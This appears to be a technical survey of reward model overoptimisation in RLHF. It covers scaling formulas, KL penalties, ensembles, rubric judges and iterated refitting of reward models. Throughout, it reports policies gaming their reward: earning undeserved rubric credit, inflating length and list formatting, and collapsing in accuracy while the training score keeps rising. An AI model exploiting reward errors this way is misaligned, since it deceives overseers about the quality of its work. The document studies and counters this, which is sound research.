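The following examples use invented coefficients. For best-of-N with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to N of about 150. By N = 60,000, the score has fallen to 0.66. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, or 20 nats. By 148 nats, it has fallen back to its starting value.

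The location of the second peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. If *b* were 0.36 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from 20 nats to 35. A KL limit that worked with one reward model may therefore be far too high or too low for the next.

The peak is fairly flat. Dividing each formula by its peak value removes the coefficients. If *u* is *d* divided by the value of *d* at the peak, the share of the best possible gain is u(2 − u) for best-of-N and u(1 − log u) for reinforcement learning.

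| KL divergence, relative to the peak | One quarter | Half | Double | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 75% | 91% | 83% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 95% | 92% | 61% |

If the formulas hold, stopping at half the ideal divergence loses only 5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Overshooting the ideal by some factor always loses more of the gain than undershooting it by the same factor, so a team that is unsure should stop early.

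### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep *a* the same for every size of reward model and let only *b* fall as the size grew. A smaller *b* makes the peak later and higher.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did no better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 did much better. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues instead that what matters is accuracy among the best responses, which an average over all pairs can hide.

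Policy size affected the optimal stopping point less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same score, though its gold score peaked higher. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) computed the highest possible score at each KL divergence. Best-of-N came close to that maximum on summarisation and safety tasks, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it. A cap on KL divergence, in nats, therefore applies only to the method used to derive it.

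Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one for the peak itself. Suppose that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that developers have M comparisons, and that any given response is a possible answer to a fraction *p* of prompts. No method whose policy stays within K nats of the starting one can then gain more than

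σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first term in the minimum comes from the limited divergence and the second from the limited data. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

In the experiments, the peak gold score grew almost linearly with √(log M), with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy. A straight line in log M fitted that proxy's results about as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments covered best-of-N and a reweighting of the starting policy's samples, but no policy training. The bound explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. The proof that the bound is nearly achievable uses a reward model that gives each response its expected true reward given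 the labels, so optimising further against it neither helps nor hurts. Real reward models make systematic errors, so optimising further against them can lower the true reward.

### Newer judges and rubrics

Many newer systems replace the small reward model with a language model that grades each response against a *rubric*, a list of written criteria for that prompt. The same rise and fall occurs with these graders. In a science run in *Rubric Dropout*, the score from a stronger judge peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 percentage points by step 600, a steeper decline than in the medical run, while the score from the training judge kept rising. Policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all showed the pattern.

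Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they used three frontier models to check whether the policy deserved credit on the criteria it had just started to earn credit for. On medical questions, the share of these criteria on which all three models rejected the credit rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

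Both results agree with the 2022 findings, in which better reward models postponed the peak and policy size made little difference. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of undeserved credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. But both rubric studies plotted scores against training steps instead of KL divergence, so they confirm the shape of the curves but not the formulas.

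A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model, but judges rating overall quality without the rubric preferred the starting model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. So a quality curve with no peak under one measure may have one under another.

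### KL penalties and early stopping

Early stopping needs no change to the training objective. The team saves checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest estimated true reward. A KL penalty instead slows the policy during training, more strongly the further it moves from the reference policy.

Gao and colleagues found that a penalty and early stopping had much the same effect on the gold score. Across the penalty weights they tested, that score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, but the gold score there was no better than an unpenalised policy's at the same distance. The proxy score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and Lambert describes a stronger penalty as reducing overoptimisation even at a given distance.

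A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation by itself can make the final policy worse. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against small reward models trained on preference data with 25% of the labels flipped. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to remove the decline in gold score, and the final gold score was much lower than with weaker penalties.

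Weak penalties are risky because the exact solution magnifies reward errors. Overestimating a response's reward by one point multiplies its odds by 148 when β is 0.2 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove in general that the loss from reward errors depends exponentially on the error divided by β.

They also offer a way to compare penalty weights before any training. The exact solution is a reweighted version of the starting policy, so the true gain at a given β is

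Σ wᵢ·gᵢ − (average of the gᵢ), with wᵢ proportional to e^(rᵢ/β).

The responses come from the starting policy, rᵢ is the reward model's score for response *i*, gᵢ is a trusted judge's score for the same response, and the weights add up to one. The team can repeat the sum for many values of β and see where the gain peaks. About 1,000 responses per prompt were enough in the experiments, though weak penalties need more because a few responses then carry most of the weight. The estimate describes a perfectly optimised policy, which PPO and GRPO did not reach, and it can't detect errors on responses outside the sample.

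### Capping or reshaping the score

Another option is to cap the reward for any one response. Together with a KL penalty, the cap also limits how much more likely any response can become. It has to apply to each response, because a limit on the average score would still let one enormous score make up for many poor ones.

The case for capping learned rewards rests mostly on argument rather than experiments. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, point out that researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in the game score to between −1 and 1. They also warn that a cap can do harm where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a ruinous one. A cap also doesn't correct errors within the permitted range. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the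 scores, so a strictly increasing transformation of them doesn't change its result.

Other methods change how much each score counts. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) gives less weight to scores that a second, independent assessment doesn't support. Its policy had a lower training score than ordinary GRPO's (0.549 against 0.564) but a higher score from an independent judge (0.317 against 0.271), so choosing between them by training score would have favoured the one the judge scored lower.

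*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so the policy can't rely on any single criterion for reward every time. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the best checkpoint's score hardly changed in medicine (31.2% without dropout, 31.5% with half of the criteria left out) and improved by about two points in science. Late in training, the science score was seven points higher with dropout than without. Since dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak, it is most useful to a team that can't tell which checkpoint is best.

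### Combining several reward models

An ensemble helps when one reward model overrates a response and the others don't. Suppose five reward models score two responses as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Response B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

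The mean still ranks response A higher because of a single outlier, while the other two rules rank B higher. Both are conservative and can also reject a good response that one member underrates.

Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. With flipped labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. In PPO, those two rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in performance, and this was a twentieth of the penalty needed with a single reward model.

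*Helping or Herding?* reported less encouraging results. It used human preference labels for two of its three tasks and found little difference between the rules for combining scores, though the mean was usually best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining seeds worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. For the largest reward models on Reddit summaries, best-of-N sampling beat the starting policy 90% of the time with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% with a single model. Few teams can afford to pretrain five models for this, and even an ordinary ensemble takes extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore aims to estimate uncertainty with less of both.

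The minimum and the spread partly depend on the arbitrary constant that each reward model can add to its scores for a prompt. *Helping or Herding?* avoided this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

No rule for combining an ensemble's scores can remove an error that all its reward models share. In *Helping or Herding?*, about 8% of responses in the dialogue data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the errors. Reward models' scores tend to differ near the boundary between good and bad responses in their training data, but far from that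 data the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the one that would result from training on the average of all possible members. If that average is wrong, adding members won't correct it. Groups of language-model judges have the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several judges instead of one made the reward smoother, but accuracy on school mathematics problems still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising.

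### When a KL penalty cannot help

A KL penalty is useful if the policy has to move a long way to reach badly overrated responses. Kwa and colleagues proved that this fails when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not rare enough. Formally, if X is the error on a response from the starting policy, then

e^(t·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0,

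so the chance of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that chance is 1/x³:

- Errors above 1,000 have probability 10⁻⁹. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 or more, at a cost of 0.15 nats.
- Errors above 1,000,000 have probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that gives such responses 0.1% of the time raises its average score by about 1,000 or more, at a cost of 0.03 nats.

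The gain from errors grows a hundredfold while the KL divergence shrinks, and this continues without limit. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the true reward doesn't improve at all. The penalised objective then has no maximum for any β, and a team watching the KL divergence would notice nothing unusual. With an exponential tail, by contrast, where the chance of an error above *x* is e^(−x), a policy would need a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats to gain 10 points from errors.

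Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found little sign of them. A 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, though the distribution of its scores on random text was less clear. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable under the policy that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by 0.02. Real training would also rarely find a response that the policy writes once in a billion samples.

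This is reassuring but not conclusive. A sample of 16,000 is too small to tell us much about one-in-a-billion events, and a light-tailed score suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Light-tailed errors are also not enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues showed that optimisation keeps raising the true reward if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality, but the declines that Gao and colleagues observed suggest that real errors are not independent. The straight-line reward model in the earlier worked example has light-tailed errors, and the true reward still falls once the policy passes the optimum. A KL penalty can limit that kind of damage, because the policy has to move far to cause it.

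### Choosing a stopping point

A team cannot tell from the training score when to stop optimising. In all four of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the score was highest at the last checkpoint or the one before it, even where quality had peaked midway. The team needs a second source of information, and the best one is a small round of fresh labels.

People or a trusted judge can compare the current policy's responses with those of the best earlier checkpoint on the same prompts. About 400 comparisons give a margin of error of five percentage points on the win rate. If the current policy clearly loses, the team stops training and keeps the earlier checkpoint. *Rubric Dropout* ran its stronger judge only every 20 steps because it cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

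The team can space the checks widely. If it saves a checkpoint each time the KL divergence doubles, one checkpoint's KL divergence will be within a factor of √2 of the value at the peak, and by the reinforcement learning formula that checkpoint will have at least 98% of the best gain. Four hundred labels may not be enough to distinguish it from its neighbours, but choosing a neighbour instead loses little of the gain because the curve is so flat. If two checkpoints are tied, the earlier one is safer.

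A *held-out reward model*, trained on preference pairs that the training reward model never used, is more practical to run often. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimised against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. If the attainable gain grows as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, halving the data from 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 reduces that gain by only about 3%.

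A falling score from the held-out model is a good reason to stop, but a rising score is weaker evidence that it is safe to continue, because the held-out model may share errors with the reward model being optimised. In *Helping or Herding?*, an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models showed less decline than a separate language model did. A held-out model with a different base model and different labellers is less likely to miss a problem.

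Length and style are easy to track. The team can record the average length, the share of answers in list form and the amount of copying from the prompt, and compare them with the preferred responses in the preference data. If preferred summaries are slightly longer than rejected ones but the policy's summaries are twice as long as either, the policy has gone beyond anything the labellers endorsed. The team should then collect new labels rather than stop training automatically, since some changes of style are improvements. Steady length doesn't rule out overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

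For rubric-based training, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample responses, and measure how much less likely the same policy is to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. The result is promising, but four runs are few, and until other teams have repeated it, a few hundred fresh labels are a safer basis for deciding how far to optimise.

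## Updating the reward model during training

A team can use fresh labels on the current policy's responses to decide when to stop training. It can also add them to the preference data, refit the reward model and continue training. Researchers have done this since the first large experiments on learning from comparisons, because training against a reward model fitted only once sometimes led to odd behaviour.

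### Collecting labels in rounds

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and to control simulated robots. People compared short clips of the agents' behaviour, normally throughout training. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the agents did worse, sometimes in strange ways. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies.

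Chatbot developers later adopted the same practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic described theirs in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of high-scoring responses in the data. Their best current policy wrote many such responses, so they had crowdworkers compare its outputs and added these comparisons to the data. About once a week, they retrained the reward model and trained a new policy. To check that the gain didn't come only from having more data, they trained two reward models on the same number of comparisons, but included data from later rounds for only one of them. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with that reward model.

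Touvron and colleagues at Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2 (2023). They warned that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the policy's responses differ from its training data, so they gathered new pairs from the latest policy before each round of tuning. One version of the policy, fine-tuned only on the best samples from its predecessor, became worse at writing rhyming verse, and they fixed this by adding back top samples from earlier versions. Those samples trained the policy, not the reward model, but a team updating a reward model must also decide whether to keep old preference pairs.

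### What to carry over from one round to the next

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested that choice and two others in a simulation. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion supplied the labels. Each of the four rounds had three steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labels the better one.
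2. The researchers fit a new reward model, always starting from the same pretrained checkpoint.
3. They train a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

They ran eight seeds for every setting except one.

| Carried over | Options tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | The newest round's; all rounds' pooled; a sample from all rounds, as large as one round | Pooling was best, and the sample was slightly better than the newest pairs alone |
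| Reward models | The newest; the mean or minimum score of all so far; an average of their weights | Combining models brought no clear gain at 70 million parameters |
| Policy | Restart from the fine-tuned model; continue from the last policy; start part-way between the two | Restarting was safest |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that distance with all three ways of choosing the pairs, as long as the policy restarted each time. Pooling led most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

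By the fourth round, pooling gives the reward model newer pairs and also four times as many. The variant that used only the newest pairs helps to separate these effects. Its fourth reward model had no more data than the first, yet its policy held up much better at high KL divergence. Fresh pairs therefore help even when the dataset doesn't grow, though this setting had only four seeds. The same-sized sample from all rounds did only slightly better, which suggests that most of pooling's further advantage came from the amount of data, not from mixing old pairs with new.

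Wolf and colleagues didn't test 4,000 pairs collected from the starting policy alone, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the total improvement a larger first batch would have produced. The amount of data may also matter more than usual here. Gao and colleagues, in a different set-up, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A team that already has 100,000 comparisons may gain relatively more from collecting new ones from the current policy.

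Each refit mostly changed which responses the reward model scored accurately. The researchers put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions, not just their averages. The difference shrank as the restarted policy began to produce responses like those in the latest preference data, then grew again as the policy moved beyond them. This growth occurred in every round but was fastest in the first. The PPO runs used a KL penalty weight of only 0.0001, so the policies moved much further from their starting point than most teams would allow, and overoptimisation was probably worse than in ordinary use.

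With larger reward models (160 million parameters), by the fourth round, averaging the scores of all rounds' models or taking the lowest score gave results close to those from pooling. But a team that can store four reward models can usually also store the pairs used to train them, and pooling requires only one reward model during policy training.

### Why a damaged policy is hard to repair

Improving the reward model did not fix a policy that had already overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of entropy, because the policy's responses had become so alike that PPO had few alternatives to reinforce. When the policy was instead restarted each round, using the same kind of sampled preference data,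 it kept improving.

Starting the policy part-way between the previous round's initial and final weights worked better than continuing from the final weights. The average gold score rose steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Restarting from the fine-tuned model avoids this problem, but it requires repeating all the policy training and limits how far the policy can get in one round. Bai and colleagues also restarted their policies, as did Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in the reward-repair experiments.

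### Does repeated refitting settle down?

Refitting the reward model changes the policy, which changes the responses used in the next refit. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model *performatively stable* if refitting it on responses from the policy trained against it produces the same model. A theorem from 2020 guarantees that repeated refitting converges quickly to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO doesn't generally satisfy this condition.

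The earlier straight-line example shows what can go wrong. The true reward is 2z − z², the policy's responses have mean *m*, and the reward model is a straight line. Suppose that each round has unlimited labels and trains the policy all the way to the optimum of the penalised objective, with β = 0.1. If the team uses only the newest data, restarts the policy at 0 and measures KL divergence from there, the new mean is

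(1 − m) / (8β),

where *m* is the previous policy's mean. If it instead continues from the previous policy and measures KL divergence from that policy, the new mean is m + (1 − m)/(8β). The table compares these with pooling equal amounts of data from every round.

| Policy mean after round | Restart, newest data | Restart, pooled data | Continue, newest data, moved KL reference |
|---|---|---|---|
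| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | −0.31 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| 4 | −0.80 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

With only the newest data, the policy swings more widely each time. The first policy overshoots the optimum, so the next line slopes downwards and sends the restarted policy below zero. The line fitted there slopes steeply upwards. Pooling steadies the process because responses from both sides of the peak stay in the data. The policy settles near 0.46, fairly close to 0.56, where the true reward minus the KL penalty is highest. Since labels are unlimited here, pooling doesn't help by reducing noise. A stronger KL penalty, with β above 1/8, would also stop the swings.

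Moving the KL reference lets the policy reach the true optimum, m = 1, because the penalty vanishes once the policy stops moving. But when β is below 1/16, this version swings out of control too. The linear reward model is also an extreme case of one that cannot represent the true reward. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, restarting with only the newest pairs led to better results in later rounds, not wider swings.

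### Correcting the old pairs instead of collecting new ones

New labels take money and time, so several methods try to adapt the reward model without them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann and colleagues, reuses the original preference pairs and gives more weight to those the current policy would be more likely to write. For the current policy π and the starting model π₀, the new loss is

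E[ w · ( −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) ) ],

w = π(chosen|x) · π(rejected|x) / ( π₀(chosen|x) · π₀(rejected|x) ).

The reward model can be refitted on the original pairs by weighting each pair by the product of its two responses' probability ratios, current policy to original. If both responses have become twice as likely, the pair gets a weight of four. The labels need no correction, because people's preference between two given texts doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. As the number of pairs grows, the weighted fit approaches the best reward model for the current policy, while an unweighted fit may not if the model is misspecified.

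The method refits the reward model in stages:

1. Train the policy on 100,000 samples, using the ordinary reward model.
2. Refit the reward model to the same pairs, weighted for the policy as it now is.
3. Make that policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's value network and the optimiser, and train on another 100,000 samples.

The second and third steps can be repeated. Ideally, the reward model would be refit after every policy update, but that would take too much compute, and refitting more often than every 100,000 samples also gave worse final results. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the cause is PPO's value network, which starts over after each refit and predicts rewards poorly for roughly the first 20,000 samples. GRPO and RLOO have no value network, so a shorter interval might work better for them.

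The reference moves because the refitted model should be accurate near the current policy, so the KL penalty should measure distance from there.

The table gives each policy's win rate against the dataset's reference responses, as judged by a gold model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task and policy | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
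| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO instead of PPO) | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, and the others are single runs. PPO and the three-stage method both used 300,000 samples, so the large summarisation gains don't come from more policy training. The extra refits raised the running time by 19%. The advantage also held when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, with win rates of 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% after three stages. In a single longer run, the win rate reached 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five.

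### How much does the weighting contribute?

The method changes several things, and moving the KL reference seems to account for most of the gain. In a single-seed test with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, Ackermann and colleagues added the changes separately:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with moved KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
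| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference alone raised the win rate by 7.9 points. The full method added another 1.1 points with two stages and 4.2 with three. In the main summarisation experiment, the standard deviation between seeds was about two to three points, so one seed isn't enough to establish a 1.1-point difference.

The weights themselves were also very weak. Full importance weights for whole responses vary enormously, so the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001. A pair whose combined probability has grown by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ then counts e^0.1 times, or about 1.1 times, as much as an unchanged pair. The main experiments compressed the weights even further by dividing by a mixture of the two policies' probabilities instead of by the starting model's alone:

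w = [ q / (0.9 + 0.1q) ]^0.001, where q is the full weight.

The expression in brackets cannot exceed 10, so no pair had a weight above 1.002. A pair whose probability had shrunk by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ still had a weight of 0.9, so the loss is hard to distinguish from an unweighted one. The researchers liken the exponent to averaging over the tokens of a response, but for their 106-token chatbot answers, averaging would require an exponent near 0.01, ten times the one they used.

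Without the mixture, win rates showed no trend as the weighting got stronger, which suggests that weighting doesn't matter much. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. Over this range of exponents, the weight of a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely rises from 1.1 to 20.

A comparison with an unweighted refit is missing. A second reward model fitted to the same pairs, with different random choices, would make partly different errors. *Helping or Herding?* found that a policy becomes highly tuned to the particular reward model that scores it, so replacing that model might by itself remove the reward for some of the flaws the policy had learned to exploit. This is a guess, but it would explain why almost uniform weights seemed to help.

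The small experiment in which the policy picks points in a square gives better evidence for the weighting. The researchers used the full weights, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages while ordinary PPO stalled. So the correction can work when the weights are manageable, but they seldom are for whole texts. The correction also requires the starting model's probability for every response in the data, so it doesn't suit pairs from unknown or closed models.

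Moving the reference without correcting the reward model can lower the true reward. In the straight-line example with β = 0.1, the policy moves a further 1.25 at each stage if the line is not corrected, and after two stages the true reward is well below its starting value. In the summarisation test, the original penalty was probably just holding the policy too close to its starting point. Weakening it also improved PPO, though not to the level of the full method. *ProRL* (2025), a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, also resets the reference.

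### Using the policy's unlabelled responses

Weighting the old pairs can't provide information about responses unlike any in those pairs. Other methods add responses from the current policy and use a substitute for the missing labels.

*Pseudo-labels* come from a rule or a model instead of a person. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) sampled ten answers to each instruction from the trained policy and grouped those with the same meaning. If the largest group was big enough, they labeled its highest-scoring answer as better than a random answer from another group. They then refitted the reward model to the human-labeled and pseudo-labeled pairs together and trained a new policy from the fine-tuned model.

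The simulated win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2%, and the win rate with human judges from 55.1% to 57.4%. With 805 instructions, these gains are close to the sampling error. Lang and colleagues also used the new responses without labels, by training the reward model's internal representation to keep what two answers to the same instruction have in common. This gave a simulated win rate of 49.1%.

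When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented pseudo-labelling, it did worse than PPO on summaries, at 57.1% against 62.9%, and its results varied widely between seeds. On the chatbot task it helped one policy and hurt the other. The rule makes more sense for a question with one right answer than for a summary, where the most common version may not be the best. The rule is also likely to fail when the reward model most needs a refit. If a policy has learned to begin most answers with the same false claim, the largest group will contain that claim, and the new pairs will train the reward model to reward it.

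*MetaRM* uses meta-learning, here a training step that first adjusts the reward model for the new responses and then learns from the old labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, started from the observation that reward models give increasingly similar scores to a policy's responses as training continues. Each update has three parts:

1. Temporarily change the reward model's weights to spread out its scores for the current policy's responses.
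2. Compute the ordinary loss on the original pairs with those changed weights.
3. Apply the resulting gradient to the original weights.

The update gives more influence to old pairs that the model can learn from while also spreading the new scores further apart. The table gives the share of 100 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the fine-tuned model. Ties count as neither a win nor a loss.

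| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 39% | 51% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% | 67% |
| 4 | 64% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 72% |

The rise over several rounds is encouraging, and human judges saw nearly the same pattern. But Dou and colleagues compared the best round with ordinary PPO, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of meta-learning from that of repeated training. The method also increases reward variance without any evidence about which new response is better. In the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward kept rising while the win rates fell. The same group published the method in 2025 as *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*.

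*Domain adaptation* is meant to make the reward model rely on features that old and new responses share. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained one part of a network to tell labelled source texts from unlabelled target texts, and trained the underlying representation to make the two hard to tell apart. At the same time, they trained a reward head on the source labels. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring from English to other languages, and from 67.1% to 70.3% from tidy text to ordinary internet posts.

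Those tests changed the language or style, not the policy. When the policy changes, the method could remove information that the reward model needs. New responses may differ from old ones because they are better or because they exploit an error in the reward model, and a representation that hides the difference would also hide which of these caused it. Unlabelled data also did not fully replace labels when the task changed. A reward model trained on short arguments and adapted to long essays reached a correlation of 0.58 with human grades, compared with 0.86 for one trained on labelled essays.

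*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy generates its text. A small component learns to use them and needs little enough compute to be updated in every round. This gives the reward model information about how the policy is changing, but the fact that a response is new does not show whether it is good.

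### Training the reward model alongside the policy

Updating both the policy and the reward model at every step gives the policy less time to exploit any one error in the reward model. But it needs a continuous supply of labels, which is easiest to get when a program can identify some good answers with high confidence.

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, updated the reward model during training on mathematics problems. In a test, 96% of the answers their rule-based checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers, mostly because it couldn't parse unusual formats. They used a learned reward model to score all the rollouts and the checker only to build preference pairs. For each problem, they took a rollout that the checker accepted and had a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. They then trained the reward model to score the original higher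 than the rewrite.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Learned reward, fixed | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Learned reward, updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Updating the reward model prevented a severe failure. With the fixed model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 while accuracy collapsed. With updates, the training reward stayed around 0.5. Joint training beat the checker alone by only half a point, so it did more to make the learned reward usable than to improve on the checker, which already worked.

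The reward model's score on a public test set did not indicate whether the policy would exploit it. The reward model that was kept fixed scored 89.4% before the policy exploited it, and the one that was updated stayed near 89.7% throughout training. A few exploitable errors can ruin a policy without noticeably changing the reward model's average accuracy on other models' answers.

Frequent updates to the reward model are not enough without something reliable to anchor them. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a reward model that scored its internal representation of a video. With the reward model fixed, 1,000 training steps raised the reward from 0.64 to 0.74, while a motion score fell from 68 to 28. They then refitted the reward model on the generator's latest samples throughout training. In their first version, the motion score initially rose but had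 fallen to 17 by step 450. A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse, and the score was 19 by step 750.

The version that worked updated the reward model about ten times for each generator update and used real videos to anchor both models. The reward model learned to prefer good real videos to both generated videos and poor real ones, so it couldn't succeed just by detecting generated footage. The generator learned to match the score and features of a real video for the same prompt, and it gained nothing from scoring higher than the real one. At step 600 the motion score was 87, and the average over six quality measures was 84.1, compared with 81.4 before training. Image quality and subject consistency were still somewhat lower than before training.

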